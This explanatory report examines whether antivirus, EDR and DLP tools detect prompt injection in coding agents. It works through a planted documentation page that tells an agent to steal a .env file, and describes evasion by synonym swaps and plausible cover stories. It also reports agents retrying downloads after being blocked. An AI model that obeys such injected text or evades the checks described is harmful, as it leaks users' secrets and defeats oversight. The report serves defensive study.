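# Can data loss prevention and endpoint security tools detect prompt injection, and what must be added to them?

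## What prompt injection is and what it means to detect it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker gets the model to read text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of the software's operator or user. A few sentences in an email or web page can be enough, with no virus or stolen password. The name dates from 2022. OWASP, a foundation that catalogues software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among attacks on language-model applications, as David C notes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

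Most organisations already run three kinds of security software. Antivirus looks for malicious files and programs using known patterns and suspicious features. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) records processes, files and network connections on an endpoint, such as a laptop or server, and raises alerts on suspicious behaviour. Data loss prevention (DLP) recognises sensitive data and issues a warning or blocks the transfer when that data moves somewhere policy forbids. Whether any of them can detect a prompt injection depends partly on which parts of a system the tool monitors and partly on what counts as detection.

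### Language models, agents and tool calls

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. It can only take into account text that fits in its context window, the limited amount it can process at once. The application fills that window with the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents the task calls for. These sources deserve very different degrees of trust. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) points out that the software nevertheless joins them into a single token sequence, and the same layers of the model process all of it.

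An agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools over several steps. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists the usual parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model cannot open a file or fetch a page by itself, so it writes a tool call, a request in an agreed format that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context window, and the model uses the enlarged text to choose its next step. Many agents find and call outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

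Everything a tool returns enters the same context window as the user's instructions, which gives attackers a second route. In direct prompt injection, the malicious instruction is in the user's own prompt (*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, 2026). In indirect prompt injection, it is in something the system reads while working, such as an email, a web page, a file or a tool response. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) was an early description of the indirect form. The indirect attacker can put text where the agent will find it but cannot change the agent's instructions or code. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in their CV asking for approval, and the model may grant it.

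### A coding agent and a file of secrets

One example will serve from here on. It comes from Microsoft, in its documentation for a product that is meant to stop exactly this attack. A programmer asks a coding agent a question about a software project. To answer it, the agent fetches the project's documentation page. The page contains hidden text telling the agent to read a file called .env and send its contents to an outside address. By convention a .env file holds the passwords and access keys that a program needs to run. If nothing intervenes, the attack goes like this:

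1. The agent fetches the page, and the hidden text enters the context window.
2. The model writes a tool call to read .env.
3. The program around the model reads the file and adds the secrets to the context window.
4. The model writes a tool call to send them to the attacker's address.
5. The computer opens a connection and the secrets leave.

The agent runs with the programmer's own permissions, so the operating system has no reason to refuse any of this.

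Text with a similar aim is already on the open web. *Breakdown*, a summary by the vendor Abbi Labs, relays a finding dated 5 December 2026 from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found 531 domains serving an identical file, presented as a backup routine, with instructions for coding agents to copy a project's whole history to an outside server. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent followed the instructions.

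### Why there is no complete fix

Prompt injection looks very much like SQL injection, an attack security engineers already know. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by name and builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can add their own commands, and the database will run them. The attack is nearly thirty years old and peaked around 2010. It is now rare on websites because parameterised queries prevent it. The programmer sends the database a query with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that the database engine cannot interpret that text as an instruction, whatever it contains.

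David C reports that many people with web security experience assume prompt injection works like SQL injection, and considers this assumption dangerous. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can specify which is which. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it, so it has no separate place for data such as the documentation page. An application can wrap the page in markers and instruct the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and the instruction are also just tokens. On this argument, training a model to favour instructions over data and screening text for injections have the same limitation. These measures can lower the odds of a successful attack, but they don't build a distinction between instructions and data into the underlying technology. David C therefore thinks it very possible that no one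 will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into using them on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so developers can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, or keep models out of jobs that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C therefore advises logging what the model and its tools do and putting fixed limits on what they may do. The NCSC followed the post in August 2026 with a call for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

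A model's internal state carries some trace of the difference between instructions and data, so it is too strong to say, literally, that the model makes no distinction between them. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, and the probes could distinguish instructions from data even after changes in content and format. But this trace does not necessarily determine what the model does next. Yu and colleagues reduced the success of attacks by editing the internal state at well-chosen positions, but the edits that worked for one input channel transferred poorly to others.

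Gupta and Tembey cite clearer evidence for this from Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had met an injection and a probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of them, the model's own text identified the risk, but the model still took a non-defensive action. The part of David C's claim that matters for security therefore holds, because current models do not *enforce* a boundary, whatever they may represent internally.

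### Three things "detect" can mean

If the model does not reliably refuse injected instructions, something else has to detect the attack. A tool could detect the malicious text, the action it causes the model to take, or the data as it leaves. People use "detect" for all three, often without saying which, and a tool that does one may be useless for another.

In the example, a detector could first recognise the hidden text when the documentation page comes back from the web, before the model reads it. Catching the injection here prevents everything that follows, but it also raises alarms over attacks that would have failed, because the model might have ignored the text. Gupta and Tembey therefore treat the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as distinct events. *ActGuard* (2026), a paper on auditing agents' actions, also points out that a tool's output may contain legitimate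 guidance for the task alongside the malicious instruction. Documentation is full of instructions that the agent *should* follow, so a filter that discards the whole page may also discard the answer to the programmer's question.

To recognise the hijacked action, a detector would check the model's requests to read .env and to send its contents out. Neither step helps answer the programmer's question. But a coding agent can have legitimate reasons to open .env, such as finding out why a program cannot log in to its database. The action is suspicious only relative to the task, so the detector needs to know the task. *ActGuard* describes one way to do this. At each step, the system predicts which tools the agent might plausibly use next. If the agent picks a different tool, the system searches the earlier text for the passage that led to the choice and checks it for malicious intent. If it finds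 any, it masks the passage and has the agent choose again.

A hijacked agent looks the same as one doing its job unless its actions are compared with the task it was given. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent that an attacker misuses to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent acts under a trusted identity, the audit logs appear legitimate and the misuse is discovered late.

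A tool can recognise the data without knowing why the agent acted. In the example, it inspects the outgoing request, finds something that looks like an access key and blocks the request. The same check would stop a careless employee from sending the key. However, it happens only when the data is about to leave, and it helps only against theft. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which causes damage without any data leaving.

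### Where the evidence arises

Each kind of detection needs evidence, and an attack leaves its evidence in several places.

| Place | What the .env attack leaves there |
|---|---|
| Text entering the model | The documentation page with its hidden text; later, the secrets themselves |
| Model output | Any reasoning the model writes down, and its answer to the programmer |
| Tool call | The request to read .env, and the request to send its contents, with the address |
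| Operating system | A program opening .env, and perhaps a new process that does the sending |
| Network | A connection to the outside address, usually encrypted, with the secrets inside |
| Provider's cloud | The prompts and responses that passed through the model company's servers |

Antivirus monitors files and programs in the operating system, EDR monitors the operating system and the device's network connections, and DLP monitors sensitive data leaving through the operating system or those connections.

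In their traditional form, none of the three reads the text entering the model, the model's output or the tool call, which hold the evidence of why something happened. Microsoft has begun to extend its endpoint product, Defender for Endpoint, in that direction. A preview feature inspects the user's prompt, the tool call before it runs and the tool's response afterwards. It does so through agent hooks, which are defined points in an agent's operation where outside software can inspect an action and stop it. Microsoft's page gives no measurements of how well this works. But Microsoft already had full access to process and file records on Windows, so its decision to add the hooks suggests that those records were not enough. An agent that runs entirely in the provider's cloud raises a separate problem, because it may leave nothing on the user's laptop beyond an open browser tab.

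### False positives and AUROC

Claims about detectors often cite the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that a detector wrongly flags. Even at a rate of 1%, most alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If an agent reads 1,000 harmless pages and one injected page in a day, the detector will raise about ten false alarms. If it also catches the injected page, about one alarm in eleven is real.

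False alarms add up with agents, because a single task involves several tool outputs and one false alarm can stop the whole task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this on tool outputs known to be harmless, taken from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. It gave the maximum score, 1.00, to an output that only confirmed a password had been updated.

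Most detectors produce a score of this sort, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. AUROC measures how good the scores are without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A detector with a higher AUROC can catch fewer injected pages when the user accepts no false alarms. AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one injected and one harmless page, in which the injected page scores higher. Three injected pages and ten harmless ones make 30 pairs. Suppose detector A scores the first injected page above all ten harmless pages, the second above eight and the third above six. It ranks 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.80. Detector B scores one harmless page above everything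 else and all three injected pages above the other nine, so it ranks 27 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.90. To avoid false alarms, the threshold has to be above the highest-scoring harmless page. At that threshold, A catches one injected page and B catches none.

This happens with real detectors too. Liu tested the detector Sheltron on AgentDojo, first with the tool output alone and then with the user's request added, a use that Sheltron's documentation does not cover. With the request added, the AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but the share of injections caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. Liu argues for reporting the catch rate at a low false positive rate because an agent meets far more harmless text than injected text. That figure is also more useful than the AUROC to people who have to respond to the alarms.

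An AUROC also depends on which meaning of "detect" the testers used. Gupta and Tembey, of the security firm Operant AI, tried 2,000 attacks on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, of which 800 succeeded. They then adapted five methods that read a model's internal state and tested each against the same 1,000 harmless prompts. Two of these were PIShield, which is trained to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones, and Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the trusted instruction. Their overall AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.793 and 0.794.

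PIShield scored 0.898 when only failed attacks were counted and 0.637 when only successful ones were. Attention Tracker scored 0.691 and 0.949 respectively. The gaps were in the same directions on a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. PIShield seems closer to detecting the injected text, and Attention Tracker closer to detecting that the model has been hijacked. The overall figures for Qwen don't show this difference. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a model over the internet could not run either.

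## Antivirus: scanning files for known patterns

Antivirus checks files when a program saves, opens or runs them. In the .env attack there may be no file to check, because the agent can load the documentation page into memory and pass it straight to the model. But injected text is often in a file, such as one in a code project that a programmer has downloaded, so we will assume that the antivirus program can inspect the page.

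### How antivirus judges a file

The quickest check computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and compares it with the hashes of known malware. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, so this check catches only exact copies.

Analysts catch altered copies of a malicious program by writing signatures, which are byte patterns that recur in every version. They prefer patterns the program needs in order to work. Many analysts write these rules in a language called YARA. Signatures work fairly well on programs because an attacker can't change code freely without breaking it. But an attacker can replace every word of a prompt injection or translate it, and a language model may still act on it.

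Heuristics look for suspicious features, such as code scrambled to hide its purpose, instead of known content. The documentation page is a valid text file with no code, so it has few such features.

Antivirus can also run a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and watch what happens. A text file does nothing there unless the sandbox contains an agent that reads it, and even then the harm can be hard to see. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with malicious skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task, so a malicious instruction in one can act as a prompt injection. When the malicious part was a script, a successful attack left a median of seven matching traces, such as file accesses and network connections. For attacks written only in the instructions, the researchers found no trace in the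 system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system. They had to use a language model to judge whether those attacks had worked.

Many products also score files with a model trained on past malware. Guo and colleagues tested two such classifiers, both built for software packages, on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. One caught 15.1% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. The other caught 99.5% but flagged 3,858 harmless ones, too many for it to be useful. Injection detectors, which are models trained on injected text, are a separate tool.

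### What antivirus finds in malicious skills

Skills are the best available test of antivirus against injected instructions, because they are files and researchers have collected thousands of malicious ones. Researchers usually test VirusTotal, a Google service. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining the verdicts of roughly seventy antivirus engines and web reputation services.

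Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills in the full set, with only four false alarms. It caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that came from real attackers, but 607 of those skills used the same basic trick, a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install, and two accounts had published 569 of the 703. VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of the 609 skills that the researchers classed as malware delivery, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials, the group closest to the .env attack.

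The 99.3% figure may make antivirus look more effective than it is. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (February 2026) described a skill of this type that no antivirus engine had flagged. Guo and colleagues built their collection around skills that others had already reported, so antivirus companies may have had time to add them to their lists.

OpenClaw, the project whose agent uses these skills, has VirusTotal check everything published on ClawHub, its skill marketplace. When it announced the arrangement, OpenClaw acknowledged that "a carefully crafted prompt injection payload won't show up in a threat database." The check therefore includes Code Insight, in which a language model reads the whole skill and describes what it would do. That may well help, but it isn't traditional antivirus scanning.

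Koc and colleagues, of OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, report that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review classified as malicious. I would be wary of treating that figure as VirusTotal's detection rate, because its result is one of the review's inputs.

### Blocking known phrases

David C warns against scanning for the sentences that attackers tend to use as payloads. A filter can block the best-known phrase for telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, but attackers can rephrase it in endless ways that the filter will miss. David C also advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

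In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the phrase rules of prompt-shield, a self-written open-source tool, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections, with the tool's other detectors switched off. The rules caught 63.0% of attacks overall. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions, and about 99% of attempts to extract data, which often contain a giveaway such as an outside address. They caught an average of about 37% of subtler indirect injections, which were worded like ordinary requests.

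By these figures, prompt-shield might well catch a crude version of the .env attack, since the hidden text names a file and an address. But the figures come from attacks that were not written to get past prompt-shield. Munirathinam separately tested evasion on a detector that compares text with known attacks and accepts listed synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after Munirathinam swapped the key words for synonyms missing from the list. A longer list would also risk more false alarms, since adding this detector had already raised them from three to thirteen on 339 harmless prompts chosen to resemble attacks.

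### Scanning instruction files

A more promising idea is to scan only the files that tell agents what to do, such as skills, configuration files and MCP tool descriptions. A rule can flag content that is suspicious whatever its wording. Examples are zero-width characters, which are invisible on screen but still reach the model, and instructions inside comments that a person reading the formatted page won't see. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills, found 84.2% of their vulnerabilities in the instruction file. It recommends searching there for threats, demands for secrecy and orders to act without asking the user.

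*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) tested three established code scanners, Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk Code, on 100 skills. They detected none of the prompt-injection patterns, although they found 58% to 68% of the vulnerable skills through other flaws.

Scanners designed for skills do better, at a price. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, ran four of them using fixed rules only, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills:

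| Scanner | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod (OpenClaw) | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skillspector (NVIDIA) | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillscan-security (community project) | 85.1% | 50.4% |

The last scanner blocks most attacks, but it also blocks half of everything that isn't an attack. On a collection where the malicious behaviour is mostly written in plain language, Cisco's rules caught 7.5% and NVIDIA's caught 11.8%. Both improved greatly when the researchers added a language model to read the text.

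Writing more rules would close some gaps, but harmless skills share many features with malicious ones. One skillscan-security rule, for undeclared network access, fired on 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones. Instructions to act without asking permission are also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues describe a false alarm over an instruction to start the next phase of a job without asking, which was how the skill's author wanted the job to run. Hidden characters are less ambiguous, though four of the false alarms Yang and colleagues examined came from zero-width spaces with no identifiable message.

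Attackers also have little need to hide their text. Guo and colleagues generated attacks and tested them in a sandbox, where 62.5% of those using comments, invisible characters and similar tricks worked, compared with 89.7% of those that built the whole skill around a plausible cover story. An attacker who writes the instruction in plain sight avoids the hidden-character rules and, on this evidence, is more likely to succeed.

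Scanning tool descriptions can also miss attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that a Cisco scanner using YARA rules missed 615 of 731 malicious sessions with tampered MCP servers. The paper presents a rival detector, but its explanation is convincing. The rules required exact phrases from published attacks, and the test attacks used other words. Also, 52 of the 82 tampered servers had unchanged descriptions but behaved differently, for instance by putting the injection in a tool's response, so no scan of the descriptions could have detected them.

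Pattern rules may be more useful as evidence than for making the final decision. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a system that checks each skill against 58,674 pattern rules but decides in a later stage, which also uses the skill's context and its behavior when run.

### The 0DIN demonstration

An attacker can also leave the payload out of the files. Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (June 2026). They prepared a code repository that looked like a normal project and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get it running. The agent followed the setup notes, met an error and applied the documented fix, which fetched a command from outside the repository and ran it. The command gave the attacker remote control of the computer with the programmer's permissions.

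Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner would ever catch this attack. They report no scanner test, and 0DIN sells AI security, so the claim calls for some caution. A file scan could have found the part of the setup script that fetches outside text and executes it, and scanners do have rules for that combination. The scan could not have found the payload, because it was never in the repository, and the attacker could replace it at any time without changing a file there.

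But legitimate installers do the same thing. Yang and colleagues found such rules among the causes of false alarms, and one scanner flagged the official installation command of SDKMAN, a tool for programmers. A scan of the 0DIN repository might therefore have produced a warning, but many harmless projects produce the same one. Scanning the setup notes for injected instructions would have helped even less, since they read like any other setup notes. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) says static scanners had "little to flag", which is more accurate than 0DIN's description.

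Scanners have more code to check against known patterns when the malware is in the repository itself. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its repositories after hackers planted code in them to steal credentials from people using AI coding tools.

### Malware that a hijacked agent downloads

Antivirus can still help if the injected instructions lead to malware. The skill that no engine flagged in February told users to download a program. VirusTotal found that several engines recognised the Windows program as malicious, and 16 recognised the Mac version's final program, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The engines check a file the same way whether a person or an agent downloaded it. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, a practitioner's guide to Microsoft Defender, likewise says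 Defender's antivirus should catch malware that an agent downloads.

VirusTotal's own plug-in for agents divides the work the same way. According to VirusTotal's June description (VirusTotal, 2026), it automatically submits programs for analysis but never scripts or text files. Its optional blocking applies only to exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already flagged.

This protection is worth keeping, but by the time the malware reaches the disk, the agent is already following the attacker's instructions. Blocking the file leaves those instructions in the context window, so the agent may try something else. Many attacks also need no malware. In the .env attack, the agent reads a genuine file and sends it out with ordinary tools, so antivirus has no malicious program to detect.

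## Endpoint detection and response: watching what programs do

EDR looks for suspicious behaviour, so it can raise an alert without a malicious file, even when every program involved is genuine. That gives it a better chance than antivirus of detecting the .env attack.

### What EDR records

An EDR product puts a sensor on each device. When a program starts, the sensor records its name, the user account it runs under, the full command that started it and the program that launched it. The sensor also records which files the program opens or changes and which network addresses it contacts. Linking each running program, called a process, to the one that launched it gives a process tree. A tree might show that an email program opened a document editor, the editor started a shell (a program that runs text commands), and the shell downloaded a file.

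Rules search the records for suspicious patterns. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a standard example, a document editor that starts a shell. Editing a document doesn't normally require a shell, so the combination suggests that the document contained malicious code. A rule can block the action, alert an analyst, or silently log the match for use alongside other evidence. Vendors often sort their rules by the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. "Credential access", for example, means stealing passwords and keys, and "command and control" means communicating with a server that the attacker runs.

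These rules work well when the behaviour is rare in ordinary work, but a coding agent opens shells, installs software and contacts outside servers all day.

### The .env attack in EDR records

Suppose the programmer uses Claude Code on a laptop with EDR. The sensor records a connection when the agent fetches the documentation page. It can also record the agent opening .env, either directly or through a shell, and then it records a connection to the attacker's address. If the agent used a separate program to send the secrets, the command line may show the address too. All of this happens under a program that the programmer started and a known company signed. As Canale and Soulis point out, a signature identifies who published a program but doesn't show what the program is doing now.

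The records do not include the hidden text that caused all this. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap at Uber, which runs its own monitoring system for agents on more than 7,200 machines. When an agent writes a file, EDR records the write, but not the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning or the MCP tools it called. The exchange with the model travels over an encrypted connection that system-level tools do not read. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a whole agent session therefore appears as a single item, with no way to tell which exchange led to which action. An analyst can tell that Claude Code read .env, but not whether the programmer asked it to.

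Harm is harder to trace to its cause when it comes later. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that installs a scheduled task, which contacts the attacker an hour later. By then the agent may have closed, and the process that makes the connection belongs to the operating system's scheduler. Tools that follow only the agent's process tree miss it. Tools that also track files can trace the task back to the agent, but not to what led the agent to install it.

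A simple rule that flags any process that reads .env and then opens a connection would also flag some harmless sessions. An agent that reads .env to solve a login problem may send the contents to the model provider, because the model can't answer without them. The attack follows the same sequence and differs only in the destination. An attacker can remove most of that difference by collecting the secrets through a service the targeted company already uses.

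Canale and Soulis formalise this kind of problem while studying a different question, whether a company can find unapproved agents on its Windows laptops. They split what a tool can observe about a program *p* into behaviour, β(*p*), and identity, ι(*p*). Behaviour includes the shape of the process tree and the number and timing of connections. Identity includes the names of programs, publishers and remote services. Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). Any detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

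Canale and Soulis tested this with synthetic agents and matching scripts that contacted an ordinary web service instead of an AI model. Two rules based on process trees and connections flagged all the matching scripts. The tests ran on one workstation, so they show that such scripts exist but don't measure how common they are. Canale and Soulis also accept that finer details such as timing might separate real agents from real scripts.

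To detect prompt injection, an endpoint tool has to distinguish a hijacked agent from the same agent doing its job. Identifying the software helps less here, because it is the same in both cases and the only difference may be where the data goes.

### Alerts from ordinary coding agents

*When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, reports how often coding agents trigger EDR rules, using seven days of records from its Windows customers in June 2026. It covers rules triggered by programs that coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex had started, and counts machines rather than individual alerts.

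Among rules that block an action, credential access made up 56.2% and execution (running code) made up 28.8%. Among silent rules, evading defences made up 38.5%, command and control 34.0% and execution 11.1%. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing command lines that resemble an attacker's.

The most common credential rule accounted for 42.6% of the blocking matches in that category. It detects programs that use a Windows function to decrypt passwords and other data saved by a browser. In one case, GStack, a popular set of skills for coding agents, triggered the rule by decrypting this data to automate a browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule should still have fired, because a password thief would do the same thing.

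In a more surprising case, Codex tried to download the Python programming language from the official website using a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse, and Sophos blocked it. Codex tried several variations and about ten minutes later switched to another built-in tool, which Sophos also blocked. Analysts used to treat this kind of persistence as a sign of a human attacker at the keyboard. In another case, Cursor tried to add a script to the folder of programs that start with Windows. Sophos blocked that too, but could not tell what the script was for.

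Sophos says the shift is "not large yet", and its data do not give a false positive rate. It reports shares without saying how many machines ran agents or how many of those triggered a rule, and it did not establish that every action was harmless. If an injection had hijacked one of these agents, the resulting alerts might have looked much like the others.

### Exempting agents or living with the alerts

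A company can respond by exempting agents from the rules they trigger most. The Hacker News, reporting on the Sophos data, suggests limiting the noisier execution rules according to the agent's process tree, its working folder or the reputation of the site it downloads from, while keeping the credential rules strict.

Some of these exemptions are riskier than others. A hijacked agent has the same process tree as one working normally, so an exemption based on the process tree would remove alerts about injected commands along with the false alarms. An exemption for downloads from reputable sites is less risky, because it would have let Codex install Python without also allowing a download from an unknown server.

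Keeping the credential rules strict makes sense, but it may not stop the .env attack, because the rules in Sophos's examples protect browser data and the Windows password store. A .env file is an ordinary text file in a project folder that the programmer's own software reads each time it starts. A company could add .env files to the protected list, but it would then have to decide how to handle legitimate reads.

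Leaving the rules as they are also causes problems. Canale and Soulis estimate that a false alert takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, and more if it interrupts an employee who has done nothing wrong. Blocking also stops useful work, as it did when it prevented Codex from installing Python. An analyst who closes harmless agent alerts every day is likely to look less carefully at the next one.

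### A case that the records could not settle

A case from Elastic, another security company, shows how hard one of these alerts can be to judge even after a careful investigation. On 23 July 2026, Claude Code was running on a programmer's Mac in a mode that asked for fewer approvals. Shells running under it logged in to a web application at a temporary public address, with the password visible in the command, and downloaded spending figures. The session also opened a tunnel, a connection that makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. It then installed settings to restart the tunnel automatically and check every minute that it was working.

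Several of Elastic's rules fired, for unusual network connections, listing running processes, and an AI tool setting up a program to run again after a restart. No single rule covered the whole sequence, so analysts had to assemble it from separate alerts. The same Mac had produced alerts for days beforehand, many of them about Claude Code starting harmless programs. One involved a command that printed Claude Code's own login token, which is documented behaviour.

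Elastic gives two possible explanations. The programmer may have been using the agent to manage a private dashboard remotely, which would explain the tunnel, the login and the regular checks. Or someone may have been using the agent to keep unauthorised access to the machine. The records fit both explanations, and the reputation of the web addresses did not help distinguish them, because programmers and attackers use the same free tunnel services. The programmer's request to the agent might have shown which was correct, but Elastic's account relies on process, file and network records, which don't contain that request.

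Elastic advises analysts not to close such alerts automatically just because a trusted agent is in the process tree. This is sensible even if the programmer did ask for everything, because a private application had ended up on the public internet. Elastic also describes a simpler case on another machine, where a Cursor session tried to extract login tokens from the Mac's password store. Endpoint controls could block the attempt, and did, without information about who had requested it.

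### System calls compared with application records

Sophos and Elastic show only which alerts agents cause. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, by researchers at the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, measures how many attacks EDR-style records could reveal. The researchers ran Claude Code with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4,047 sessions, each in its own isolated container on a shared machine.

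For every session, they kept a trace of the system calls made by the agent and the programs it started, averaging about 3,500 events. They also kept the application records, which consist of the user's prompt, the descriptions of the available tools, and a transcript of the model's messages and tool calls. They call the collection Agent Cross-Layer Evidence, or ACE.

ACE covers 17 threat models, each a way of delivering an attack, usually tied to one goal, such as a file containing instructions for the agent to steal credentials. A session counted as malicious only if the attack took effect, which happened in 1,358 sessions. Another 2,293 counted as harmless, including many in which an attack was present but the agent never triggered it. ACE leaves out 396 ambiguous sessions.

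They trained or prompted ten detectors to score the sessions. Four were statistical classifiers that used counts, such as the number of programs started or addresses contacted. Six were language models that read the application records or a summary of the system calls. They ran each detector on system calls alone, application records alone, and both together.

For comparison, the researchers tested Falco, a widely used open-source tool that applies fixed rules to system calls on Linux. They used every default rule that their records could support. Falco scored an AUROC of 0.565, close to chance, because every session triggered at least one rule. The rule about reading sensitive files fired on all sessions, and the rule about starting shells fired on 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones. Falco's default rules are written for servers, where a shell is unusual, but Claude Code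 normally starts shells, reads system account files and writes hidden temporary files. A company would tune these rules before relying on them, so the result shows the weakness of the default settings and doesn't establish a limit on what Falco can do.

The trained detectors got much more from the same system calls. XGBoost, one of the statistical classifiers, scored 0.931 when it had seen similar attacks in training. With application records it scored 0.922, and with both kinds of evidence 0.988. Using both was best for all ten detectors on these familiar attacks, but the value of each kind depended on the attack:

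| Attack | System calls | Application records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret theft through log files | 0.976 | 0.586 | 0.970 |
| Direct reading of credentials | 0.882 | 0.876 | 0.978 |
| Injected shell commands | 0.846 | 0.812 | 0.915 |
| Injection in a tool's description | 0.756 | 0.783 | 0.902 |
| Injected retrieval references | 0.703 | 0.906 | 0.927 |

*Average AUROC of the ten detectors on familiar types of attack.*

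In the log-file attacks, a tool appears to do its normal job but also reads a secret and writes it to a log. The system calls include the extra reads and writes, but the transcript shows only an ordinary tool call. With injected retrieval references, text planted in material the agent looks up changes what the agent writes. This leaves a trace in the transcript but needs no unusual system calls.

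The log-file result is the best argument for using system calls, but the attack was closer to ordinary malware inside a trusted tool than to prompt injection. All of ACE's log-file thefts came from MCP servers whose code the researchers had altered, so they did not depend on the model following an instruction. When the attack put instructions in a tool's description, system calls did slightly worse than application records, and combining the two helped a lot.

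The median harmless session and the median malicious session both started programs seven times and contacted 11 outside addresses. The large differences were in a minority of extreme sessions, some of which started programs more than 20,000 times.

#### Attacks the detectors had not seen

In a harder test, the researchers measured how well the detectors caught new kinds of attack. They grouped the attacks into seven families, trained the detectors on six and tested them on the seventh, repeating this for each family. Seven of the ten detectors now did best with both system calls and application records. XGBoost scored 0.850 with both, compared with 0.750 with system calls alone and 0.703 with application records alone.

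The highest score, 0.922, came from a version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers trained on system calls alone. That figure may be too optimistic, because ACE's simulated thefts, for safety, send data to addresses reserved for documentation, which real servers never use. The model may have partly learned to recognise those addresses, and a real attacker would use others. When the researchers hid network addresses and file paths in both training and testing, the score fell to 0.759. This also removed information that a real detector could use, so the drop doesn't show how much of the score was artificial. But XGBoost, which never had the addresses or paths, scored 0.750, very close to the lower figure.

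The detectors could also depend on behavior specific to one agent. In a test with a different model and agent program, XGBoost still scored 0.842 using both kinds of evidence, but the classifier TabPFN fell to 0.662. TabPFN had relied on the number of temporary files, which Claude Code creates in every session and the other agent often does not.

In the sessions with MCP servers, XGBoost caught 86.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate when it used both kinds of evidence. These were familiar attacks, and the researchers set the threshold using the same sessions, so a company should expect a lower detection rate.

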